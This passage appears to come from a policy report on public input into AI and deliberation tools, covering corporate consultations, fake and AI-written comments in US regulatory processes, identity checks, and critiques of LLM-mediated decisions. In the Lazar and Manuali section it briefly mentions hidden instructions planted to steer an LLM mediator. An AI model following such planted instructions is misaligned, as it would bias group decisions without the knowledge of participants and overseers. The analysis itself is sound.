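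Meta has also begun collecting preferences on a larger scale for training. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* presents Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons between AI answers, made by people in five countries. The paper argues that people cannot express different values if all the answers on offer are alike, so the researchers generated more varied ones. The data may help a model serve people who disagree, but participants choose between answers without discussing them.

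### The charge of participation-washing

To assess the charge that these programmes are participation-washing, it helps to know who chose the question, who could reject the public's answer, and whether outsiders could see the steps in between.

| | Who set the question | Who could refuse the answer | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, though participants could write statements | Anthropic, for its products | The votes, the code and both constitutions |
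| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Participants' answers, the method, and reasons for refusing some changes |
| Meta, 2023 | Meta chose the subject and countries, and outside advisers checked the briefing material | Meta's product and policy teams | Stanford's full results and Meta's account of their influence |

The charge is hard to sustain against Anthropic's experiment. The organisers told participants that their rules would be used to train a chatbot, and they were. Anthropic also published the rules in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), so anyone could compare them with the company's own principles. The fair criticism is that the experiment, though successful, had very little effect on the products people use.

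OpenAI also has a reasonable defence, because it changed the Model Spec and explained why it rejected popular requests. However, its reviewers were less likely to accept changes to the rules that take priority over others, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI itself is concerned that people may find a process with so many automated steps hard to understand, which could make it less legitimate. It also did not check with participants that its proposals reflected what they meant.

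Meta is the most open to the charge, although its participants had the best opportunity to deliberate. The published questions cover topics such as bullying, chatbot memory and smart glasses. None is about whether Meta should rank posts by engagement, how it should use advertising, or whether it should end professional fact-checking in the United States. Participants could influence product features, but not the decisions central to Meta's platform power.

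Meta replies that the forums address long-term questions, so their influence may take time to appear and extend to several decisions. It has promised to publish updates. Its *Governance Innovation* says the forums "place more control in the hands of users". The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped run some of the forums, describes a larger aim of "decentralizing governance".

Participants gave Meta better information about what people want, and the company may well have built better products as a result. But "control" is too strong a word for their influence, because they cannot stop Meta from removing a feature they supported. The people whom Anthropic and OpenAI consulted have no such power either.

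### Global Dialogues and the citizens' track

Organisations that consult the public independently of the AI companies can at least choose their own questions. The Collective Intelligence Project warns in *Democracy and AI* that without alternatives, "private defaults become global rules". Its Global Dialogues collect views on AI from people in more than 70 countries, and anyone can use the data (Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*).

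The Collective Intelligence Project says one round surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries. That averages about 14 people per country, which is enough to look for broad international patterns but far too few to describe opinion in any one country.

The project wants to turn the answers into tests of AI models. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, describes one that checks how accurately an LLM predicts the views of particular groups. Independent researchers could publish the scores of any model they can access, whether or not its developer asked for public input. A poor score might embarrass a company but would not oblige it to change anything.

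The project also works closely with the companies. In addition to its experiment with Anthropic, it helped check the briefing material for the 2025 forum on AI agents and developed a round of Global Dialogues alongside the forum (Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*). OpenAI hosted an event for the project's competition to build things with the data, and an OpenAI scientist was one of the judges. Through these relationships, the public's answers can reach developers, but the project also depends on the companies' cooperation for some of its influence.

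A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants the public to have a place in the United Nations' discussions on AI. It proposes that local community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation feed into international AI governance. Its listed supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Global Citizens' Assembly, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

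The campaign published a white paper in July 2026 and, later that month, recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum unrelated to the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys. In September, it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The campaign's plan resembles the last stage of Landemore's proposal for a global AI constitution. Even if the UN agreed, the assemblies' conclusions would not bind companies until governments made them law.

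## Fake and AI-written comments in public consultations

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta recruited the people they consulted, but most government consultations accept comments from anyone, often without checking their identity. Someone can therefore make an unpopular position look popular by inventing participants. This happened on a huge scale in the United States before LLMs were in common use.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

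In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadband in the United States, asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record, and repealed the rules that year. In May 2021, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to Arbel (2021).

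About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a $4.2 million campaign by Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T, Comcast and Charter. That is roughly 50 cents per comment. The industry had hired marketing firms to sign people up as supporters of repeal by offering gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all the firms made up the responses instead, according to the investigators' report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021). The scheme also produced 500,000 fabricated letters to Congress, according to *New York Attorney General Finds the Broadband Industry Funded Illegal Scheme* (2021), a press release from the campaign group Free Press.

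The other fakes supported net neutrality, and one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them (The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*). The student and the industry's campaign together account for about nine-tenths of the fakes and most of all the comments the FCC received.

James fined companies over the scheme, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). But the investigators found no evidence that the internet providers had directly known of the fraud, Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) states. Their findings came more than three years after the repeal. The fake comments may not have changed the outcome, because the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal. The investigators concluded that many of the fake comments gave the FCC "cover" for the decision.

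### Southern California's gas heater rules

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract only a handful of comments.

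The Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" (article republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*). Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database, which would mean about 4% responded.

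Nobody has established how many of the named people had agreed to the messages sent in their names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency's staff contacted 172 of them and received five replies. Two people confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about one. Even if those five were a random sample, the share who had not agreed could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff also noticed that several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, though an advocacy service might send genuine messages that way too. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted.

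It is also unclear whether CiviClick used generative AI. Clevinger denied using it in this campaign but confirmed that the firm offers clients AI tools for personalising messages.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but this was in a sponsored article. The board also faced other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and many speakers at the meeting worried about costs. Two members would have had to change their votes for the rules to pass. The emails could have decided the outcome, but there isn't enough evidence to separate their effect from that of the other pressure.

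In March 2026, California lawmakers urged the state's Attorney General to investigate an AI astroturf campaign, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

### Similar campaigns elsewhere

In the San Francisco Bay Area, opponents of air-quality rules sent emails through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. Takemura reports that ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they had sent nothing. An industry association called the Common Sense Coalition ran the campaign, according to a statement by its critics in CleanTechnica (2026). *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The group's claim is weak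 evidence that the emails caused the delay. In Ohio and elsewhere, officials have received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy (*Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy*, SEJ, 2026).

The most thorough check so far took place in New Mexico, where the Attorney General, Raúl Torrez, examined all 17,419 comments on an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise*, describes the findings:

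- About 60% of the comments were the same letter in favour of the project. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment each, and most listed phone numbers from outside the state.
- About 4,700 comments, most of them against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses, an average of 276 each.
- One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials said they had not authorised them.

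Internet addresses alone can't separate real comments from fake ones. A campaign group might collect signed letters at a market stall and submit them all from its office, while a fraudster could spread invented comments across thousands of addresses. Torrez said the analysis did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment, only that many comments "cannot be read as a measure of public opinion" until someone verifies them. Torrez asked the state's environment department to mark the suspicious ones as unverified and, if it could not verify them, to consider reopening the consultation. The department had already changed its comment website in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

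### False names, AI assistance and organised campaigns

News reports often treat false identities, AI-written text and organised campaigns as one problem, but each needs a different response.

Using a false identity is deceptive whether or not AI is involved. In New Mexico, some residents said their names had appeared on letters after canvassers for the data centre approached them in person. California's SB 1159 passed its final votes in both houses unanimously and became law on 30 September 2026. It bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government body, but does not cover doing so without AI (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). If CiviClick's denial that it used AI is true, the ban would not cover a repeat of its campaign, even if every name were false, though other fraud laws might.

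People who use AI to write their own comments are taking part honestly. SB 1159 allows this if they contact officials about as often as an ordinary person would. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) notes that AI help may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. It also describes Objector, a British service that scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection and writes letters and speeches. Its founders built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. The service gives residents some of the help a developer can buy from a planning consultant, but it could also leave officials with far more to read.

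AI assistance may also change which arguments people make. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to comment on proposed US federal rules and compared their output with real comments. Only 18% to 30% of the LLMs' feedback matched points people had raised. For most models, the output overlapped most with comments from government bodies, with up to 68% of their claims in common, and least with those from labour unions, with as little as 26%. If many people let an LLM choose their arguments, the comments could drift towards official views even if every sender were real. People who tell the model about their own experience may get better results.

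Organised campaigns are a normal part of politics, and a form letter can express a sincere view. But some campaigns are accused of astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as spontaneous public support. For instance, when residents of Knoxville, Tennessee, turned against the camera company Flock, the company got help from a group that uses AI to rally public support (Sledge 2026, *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*). If the people such a group recruits agree with what they send, anyone who checks their identities will find nothing wrong. Officials would need to know who organised and paid for the campaign.

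### Petitions and ballot initiatives

Many places let citizens put a law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures. The political scientist David Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that AI makes every stage of this process cheaper, from drafting the law to finding likely supporters and tailoring messages to them. He imagines a European campaign in 2029 that uses AI to get a proposal for mass deportations onto the ballot in days instead of years. In his scenario, fake personas of mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for the proposal online, and it passes with 58% of the vote.

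The story is fictional, but it illustrates a weakness that checks on voters cannot fix, because every signature and vote could be genuine even if much of the preceding debate was fabricated. Altman proposes watermarking AI-generated content, running AI platforms in the public interest and having algorithms independently audited. Watermarks would help only if the campaign's software applied them.

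A vote is much harder to fake than a consultation. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, calls a ballot probably "the most verified form of public comment we have", since voters must register and each vote counts once. In November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, most of which had begun as citizens' petitions, and chose to limit development in 40. These votes gave residents direct power over some technology projects, but Sanchez points out that a yes-or-no question is a poor way to settle details such as noise limits and water sources.

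### What each defence stops and costs

| Defence | False identities | Real people writing with AI | Organised campaigns by real people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Stops most | Allows | Allows | Loss of anonymity |
| Anonymous proof of being a unique person | Limits each person to one or a few | Allows | Allows | A new system that people must trust and be able to use |
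| Selection by lot | Stops most, if the list is reliable | Allows | Prevents a campaign from choosing participants | Leaves most people out |
| Weighing arguments | Removes the advantage of numbers, but not of false evidence | Judges the content | Treats many copies as one argument | Staff time, and an advantage for experts |

Requiring people to verify their identity could deter them from criticising an employer or a powerful official. California's open-meeting law lets people comment to local bodies under an alias. Oakland Privacy, which opposed SB 1159, argued that officials could not accurately tell human comments from automated ones without invading people's privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency might declare a real person to be an AI and ignore them.

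Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to verify participants while keeping them anonymous. A trusted body, such as a state tax office, would give each eligible person one digital credential. When the person joined a consultation, cryptography would prove that they held a valid credential without showing which one. The site would know them only by a pseudonym, which would be the same if they tried to register twice. The tax office couldn't see where the person had used the credential, and two sites couldn't tell that they had the same visitor.

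This would make it much harder for one operator to pose as thousands of people, but people could still lend or sell their credentials. A site that accepted credentials from several issuers might also have to allow each person more than one account. Adler and colleagues warn that the system could exclude people who can't get a credential, and that issuers would need checks on their power.

Some agencies are considering software that screens out AI-generated comments, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a filter could reject an honest comment that a disabled person had written with AI help, and accept a fraudulent one typed by a human. SB 1159 also allows agencies to use detection tools that AI developers must provide under an earlier law. The Assembly committee describes those tools as covering audio, images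 and video, so they would not help with emailed text.

Courts expect US federal agencies to respond to significant points in public comments, so agencies already have a reason to weigh arguments instead of counting comments. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments on federal rules and grouped near-identical ones so mass campaigns would not dominate the analysis. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered and partly agreed with another 11%. In the net neutrality case, an earlier study matched only about 1,200 comments to the FCC's responses, so the millions of copies probably added few arguments the FCC thought worth answering.

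LLMs make this grouping harder because they can word every letter differently, so officials would have to compare the letters' claims instead of their text. A thousand rewordings of an argument about heating costs would still add only one argument, but invented stories of families unable to pay could mislead officials about how common the problem was.

Judging comments by their substance can also shut out ordinary people. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) excluded comments shorter than two pages because they rarely contain detailed evidence. Individuals had written at least 8,327 of the 10,452 excluded comments. This was a research method, not agency policy, but officials who did the same would hear mainly from organisations. Experts also can't settle how much residents are willing to pay for cleaner air.

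### Which deliberation tools are exposed

Polis is vulnerable to fake accounts whenever organisers don't check that each participant is a different person. Its scoring protects minorities from a large majority, but someone could exploit this by creating accounts that always vote together. If the software treated ten such accounts as a separate opinion group, their votes could give a very low consensus score to a statement that 100 real people all supported. Coordinated raters can block a Community Note in a similar way. In Bowling Green, where voting was anonymous and some ideas received only a few dozen votes, a few fake accounts could have changed an idea's result, though people had little reason to manipulate a list of local suggestions.

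Petition sites such as Taiwan's Join depend on how well they check signatures, because a fixed number of supporters triggers an official reply. LLM tools that sort or summarise comments carry over any fraud in their input and may make it harder to notice, because a reader who sees only a list of themes will miss the repeated addresses and odd details that alerted staff in California and New Mexico.

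Taiwan's assembly on online information was much harder to flood because officials sent invitations to random phone numbers. California, by contrast, chose members of its discussion groups on AI and work by lot from people who had answered an open questionnaire, so a campaign that had supplied a third of those volunteers could have expected about a third of the places. Online assemblies may also need to check that participants are real, since Adler and colleagues warn that AI can simulate a realistic person in a video chat.

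The Habermas Machine's developers recruited their participants, which protected the experiments from large numbers of fake participants. A version open to millions would lose that protection. A forum for authorised AI delegates would have to confirm that each delegate had a real owner. Landemore's proposed consultation on an AI constitution would begin inside AI companies' chatbots. Unless an independent body checked the participants, the companies would decide which accounts belonged to real people, and therefore whose views counted in writing rules for the companies themselves.

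## Objections to the programme as a whole

Organisers can reduce fraud by checking who takes part, but some critics would object to deliberation technology even if every participant were a real person. They doubt that it addresses the source of platform power, that governments can control the tools, or that people want AI in their political discussions.

### Advice and ownership

Platforms are powerful because they own the service, hold the data and have few serious rivals. A citizens' assembly that recommends a better feed changes none of this, and the company can ignore the recommendation. Peixoto (2025) argues in *The Algorithmic Hand* that funding is a problem even before an assembly meets, because the organisations best able to fund large-scale deliberation have the least interest in results that would limit their own influence. Companies spend billions a year on lobbying and marketing,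 but it is hard to imagine one paying for an assembly on drug prices, banking rules or data privacy rather than on a harmless subject such as "innovation policy".

Peixoto also doubts that a lack of agreement holds governments back. In the United States, background checks for all gun buyers have broad support across the political spectrum, yet the policy remains stalled. Software that finds common ground is of limited use if politicians don't act on the agreement they already know about.

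Other remedies act directly on the company's position. Competition law can block a merger or break up a dominant firm. Interoperability rules would make platforms connect with rival services, so people could leave a platform without losing touch with friends who stayed. Public provision means funding a forum, such as a Decidim site, with public money.

Reisman (2025) argues in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’* that nudging large platforms to respect their users' interests will not be enough. He wants people to have a right to personal AI tools that work across services and are loyal to their users. Such a tool could filter a person's feed in place of the platform's ranking.

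| Remedy | What it could change | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | How many people one company reaches | How the remaining companies rank posts |
| Interoperability | The cost of leaving, and possibly who ranks the feed | Which rules should bind every service |
| Public provision | Who owns the forum | Whether people use it and officials respond |
| Deliberation | How well citizens have considered what they ask for | Whether anyone acts on it |

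More competition would not necessarily improve feeds. Enríquez and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which platforms competing for attention sacrifice the quality of discussion. If a regulator split one advertising-funded platform into two, both would still have a reason to rank posts by engagement. Reisman's personal tools would give individuals more choice, but legislators would still have to decide whether every platform must check who pays for its advertisements, and deliberation could help them.

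Peixoto's own answer is to use deliberation to address the rules that distribute power, including those on lobbying, political donations, media ownership and voting systems. Organised campaigns and binding votes would then give the results some force. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens made recommendations on abortion law, but the law changed only after the public voted in a referendum.

AI might also help with the campaigning. Peixoto imagines a movement using a system to predict that 5,000 more calls to legislators by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32% to 47%. No such system exists at scale, and he expects better-funded opponents would probably use one first. He calls the underlying difficulty a "bootstrap problem", because redistributing power often requires having some already.

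The objection is therefore strongest against consultations that end in advice to a company. It is weaker where deliberation informs legislation, since a state can constrain a platform without changing who owns it, as Taiwan did with scam advertisements. Deliberation and structural reform can support each other, but they compete for money and political attention. Peixoto warns that an assembly on a safe topic can reduce pressure for a more difficult reform.

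### Public bodies and their suppliers

A government that hopes to strengthen its position against technology companies may end up using their tools. Google's Jigsaw supplied the software that summarised Bowling Green's votes, and Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine.

Weinberg describes how public bodies lose control of what they buy. An agency with few technical staff writes a specification, which the supplier interprets liberally. The contract includes accountability clauses that nobody can enforce in practice, and officials routinely waive their rights to audit the software or use those rights poorly. The supplier may later change how the product works or stop selling it. Election technology has international monitoring norms, but no established standard or certification scheme covers AI tools for deliberation. Weinberg compares this to privatising election infrastructure, with far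 less scrutiny from regulators.

The lack of staff matters because AI can produce a summary much faster than people can check it. In one of Weinberg's examples, a government uses AI to process 50,000 responses in 48 hours to meet a deadline. A person reading them all in that time would have about three and a half seconds for each.

A competent auditor would read a random sample instead. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on a particular immigrant neighbourhood, as in another of Weinberg's examples. A sample of 400 comments would include about eight of theirs, which should be enough to show that a summary had left the subject out. At two minutes per comment, the check would take about 13 hours. An agency could manage that, but it needs someone who knows how to do the check and has the authority to reject the summary.

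Weinberg proposes hiring such people and setting up units to audit the software before a contract can be renewed. Bodies such as the OECD or the International Organization for Standardization would set minimum requirements. Independent testers would check whether a summarising tool preserved dissenting and uncommon views about as well as human summarisers do, and governments would not use a tool that failed. Like Noveck, Weinberg wants participants to be able to correct a summary before officials use it.

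Open-source platforms such as Deliberation.io, which Enríquez and colleagues favour, are only a partial answer if they send people's comments to a company's LLM. An agency could download a model and run it on its own computers, so that a supplier couldn't change it without notice. But this takes more technical skill than buying a finished service, and Weinberg acknowledges that public-sector hiring and pay are poorly suited to attracting people with that skill.

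None of these weaknesses is permanent, and Weinberg considers the necessary investment modest compared with what governments and philanthropists spend on developing AI. Many small towns still could not afford it, and a certificate they could trust would help them more than advice to hire a specialist.

### Keeping LLMs out of formal decisions

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) that LLMs should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, however well governments manage them, so better staff and contracts would not answer their objection. Technology companies funded many of the projects they reviewed, but Lazar and Manuali set the companies' motives aside and ask whether the tools serve democratic values.

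Their main argument concerns what they call conciliation, getting people with opposed interests to live with a common decision. Majority voting does this well because everyone can see how it works. Someone who loses by 60 votes to 40 can count the votes, and so has a reason to accept the result. If an LLM writes the group's conclusion, the loser can't inspect how it got from the opinions to the text, and running the model again might produce a different answer. The loser also can't rule out bias or hidden instructions planted to steer the model, and the temptation to plant them grows with the stakes.

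Lazar and Manuali doubt that encouraging experimental results would carry over to real politics. Volunteers who discuss rules for chatbots, like jurors, have little to gain or lose from the outcome. Lazar and Manuali suspect that almost any democratic method would look attractive under such favourable conditions. They also question whether the tools address a real shortage. Politics already produces plenty of proposals, and voters' reluctance to spend hours deliberating is a more serious obstacle than a lack of moderators.

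Lazar and Manuali are more open to AI summaries of public consultations, but would hold them to a higher standard than summaries by civil servants. Different officials make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, whereas a widely used model can repeat the same mistake in every consultation. Officials can also be held accountable for their errors. Lazar and Manuali surveyed the research in mid-2024, so their complaints about how LLMs handle long documents may be out of date. Their argument about conciliation is more durable, because a more capable model is not necessarily easier to inspect.

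Some critics would rather see LLMs improve the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue and hold leaders to account. LLMs could moderate content, re-rank social media feeds, or translate and simplify official information for people who struggle with the national language. Re-ranking would bear directly on platform power, but there is little evidence so far that it brings large benefits. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the alternative feeds reduced polarisation only slightly.

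Enríquez and colleagues accept this division and place their own proposals on the permitted side, because their AI would support discussion without making judgements for anyone.

Software can shape a decision without making it, and Lazar and Manuali concede that there is no clear line between the formal and informal spheres. After the Los Angeles fires, for example, residents voted on a list of options that experts had drawn up with the help of AI. Someone unhappy with the outcome could check the vote count much more easily than how the experts had compiled the list. Publishing the comments and letting participants challenge the list before the vote would address much of Lazar and Manuali's concern without removing AI from the process.

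### Agreement and real opposition

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe is a leading critic of the idea that reasoned discussion can overcome political conflict. As Peixoto summarises this criticism, some conflicts are irreconcilable, and the task of politics is to manage them. Deliberation favours certain speakers and ways of speaking, so it can preserve existing power relations while appearing neutral. This objection is broader than the complaint that AI mediators manufacture agreement, because it also applies to assemblies run entirely by people.

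Suppose a city uses a bridging tool to consult landlords and tenants about rented housing. Both groups want clearer contracts and faster repairs, so the tool ranks those ideas at the top. A cap on rents would move money from landlords to tenants, so the groups disagree about it and the tool ranks it at the bottom. An official who reads only the top of the list will conclude that people want clearer contracts, although most tenants may care more about rent.

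Users and platforms have a similar conflict over advertising. A company that earns money by holding people's attention can easily accept new labels and settings, but it has much more to lose from a rule against ranking posts by engagement. A consultation that looks for proposals both sides can support will therefore tend to leave the business model unchanged.

Peixoto thinks sitting on a randomly selected panel about segregation would have been the worst use of Rosa Parks's time. Her refusal to give up her bus seat helped spark a movement that made inaction politically untenable. But movements also need discussion. The civil rights organiser Ella Baker held many community meetings where people learned about politics, agreed on strategy and strengthened their resolve. They were deliberating as one side of a conflict. A union or tenants' group could likewise use software like Polis to work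 out its demands before confronting the other side.

Tessler and colleagues, who cite Mouffe, reply that a group statement can also record legitimate differences. They also describe a "meta-consensus", in which people who disagree with an outcome still accept it because the process was fair. For example, a landlord could continue to oppose a rent cap while accepting the vote that introduced it.

Some opposition also rests on mistakes about what other people think. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people the actual range of opinion increased agreement between supporters of different parties. Correcting such mistakes doesn't hide a real conflict.

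These replies show that deliberation technology doesn't have to suppress disagreement. They don't help much with the rent cap, because landlords and tenants may understand each other perfectly and still want opposite things. The tool can at least report the dispute as prominently as the points of agreement, and leave the decision to a vote or negotiation.

### The "AI penalty"

Even a well-designed process fails if people won't take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested whether AI puts people off taking part. In February 2025, they surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas for age, gender, region and education. The survey described 12 tasks in running a deliberation, such as recruiting a balanced group, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating.

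Each person read descriptions of six of these tasks, chosen at random. The survey attributed three to AI and three to human facilitators, also at random. After each one, they said how interested they would be in taking part and answered five questions about the quality of the process, such as whether they trusted it.

Attributing a task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points, where the average answer was 3.95, and the quality rating by 0.29 points, from a similar average. The drop in interest is small, about 0.15 standard deviations, but it can still matter to organisers, who often struggle to recruit people.

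The loss of interest depended heavily on what people already thought of AI. It grew by 0.13 points for each extra point on a scale of how risky they considered AI. That implies a loss of about 0.56 points for someone two points more worried than average but otherwise typical, and almost none for someone two points less worried. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide", in which people who distrust AI stay away. A sample balanced by age, sex and education could miss this divide, so organisers might need to balance attitudes to AI as well.

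As in Germany, people in the United States and Britain worry about AI. In the survey for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), respondents from the two countries rated its risks at an average of about 5.1 out of 7.

People were especially hesitant about AI summarising contributions and organising arguments, which advocates consider its most promising uses. They minded AI fact-checking much less. The researchers had not planned to compare individual tasks, so the result needs confirming.

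The best reply is that the respondents were judging tools they had never tried. Tessler and colleagues cite research on Stanford's platform in which people rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. But those people had already agreed to take part, so their satisfaction doesn't show that sceptics would accept an invitation. The German survey did measure that first reaction, but only through what people said they would do, and attitudes may have changed since early 2025.

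To build trust, Tessler and colleagues suggest explaining how an AI mediator works and publishing comparisons with human mediators. Organisers could also offer a group with a human facilitator to anyone who preferred one. That would raise costs, but people would not have to accept AI in order to have a say.

### Can AI help losers accept a decision?

Democracies rely on "losers' consent", the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result as legitimate. Lazar and Manuali fear that AI weakens it. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Ravi and colleagues tested whether AI could strengthen it by showing people the experiences behind others' opinions.

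The experiment involved 181 people in the United States and three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring decisions, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. The researchers randomly varied two parts of the process. Some participants first spent about 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and views. Some also explored a visual display of other people's positions, which an LLM had predicted from their interviews. They could click on a person to read a short biography and hear recordings of that person speaking.

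Everyone voted on each proposal and then saw a simulated decision that went against their view. The table shows how the display changed the responses of people who had not been interviewed.

| Outcome | Effect of the display, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | +0.77 |
| Trust in the decision | +0.71 |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 (just short of the usual test of significance) |
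| Support for the policy | No significant change |

People who saw the display trusted the decision more without coming to agree with it, which is what losers' consent requires. They also considered people with other views more rational and more worthy of respect, but did not become significantly more willing to talk to them.

The result is less encouraging for people who had contributed more. The interview made participants feel more heard, but among those who had taken it, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. Participants in a real deliberation are expected to be invested in this way.

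The choice of comparison group also favours the display. That group saw only the outcome and a brief justification, and several members complained in later interviews that they had been given no reasons. A written summary of the arguments, or a meeting with a human facilitator, might have raised trust just as much.

A more serious difficulty is that the decisions were made up. To make each one believable, the researchers chose which profiles to show so that the average opinion on the screen matched the announced result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a group that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a group that mostly supported it. The recordings were genuine, but this selection misrepresented the balance of opinion, and people still trusted the outcome more.

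This was a reasonable way to study losing, but it also shows that a display can lead people to trust a result that doesn't deserve it. A government or company could select sympathetic voices in the same way to make its own decision look popular. Lazar and Manuali ask whether losers have good reason to accept a result, which a rise in reported trust can't establish. In a real decision, people would need a way to check that the voices they heard reflected everyone who took part.
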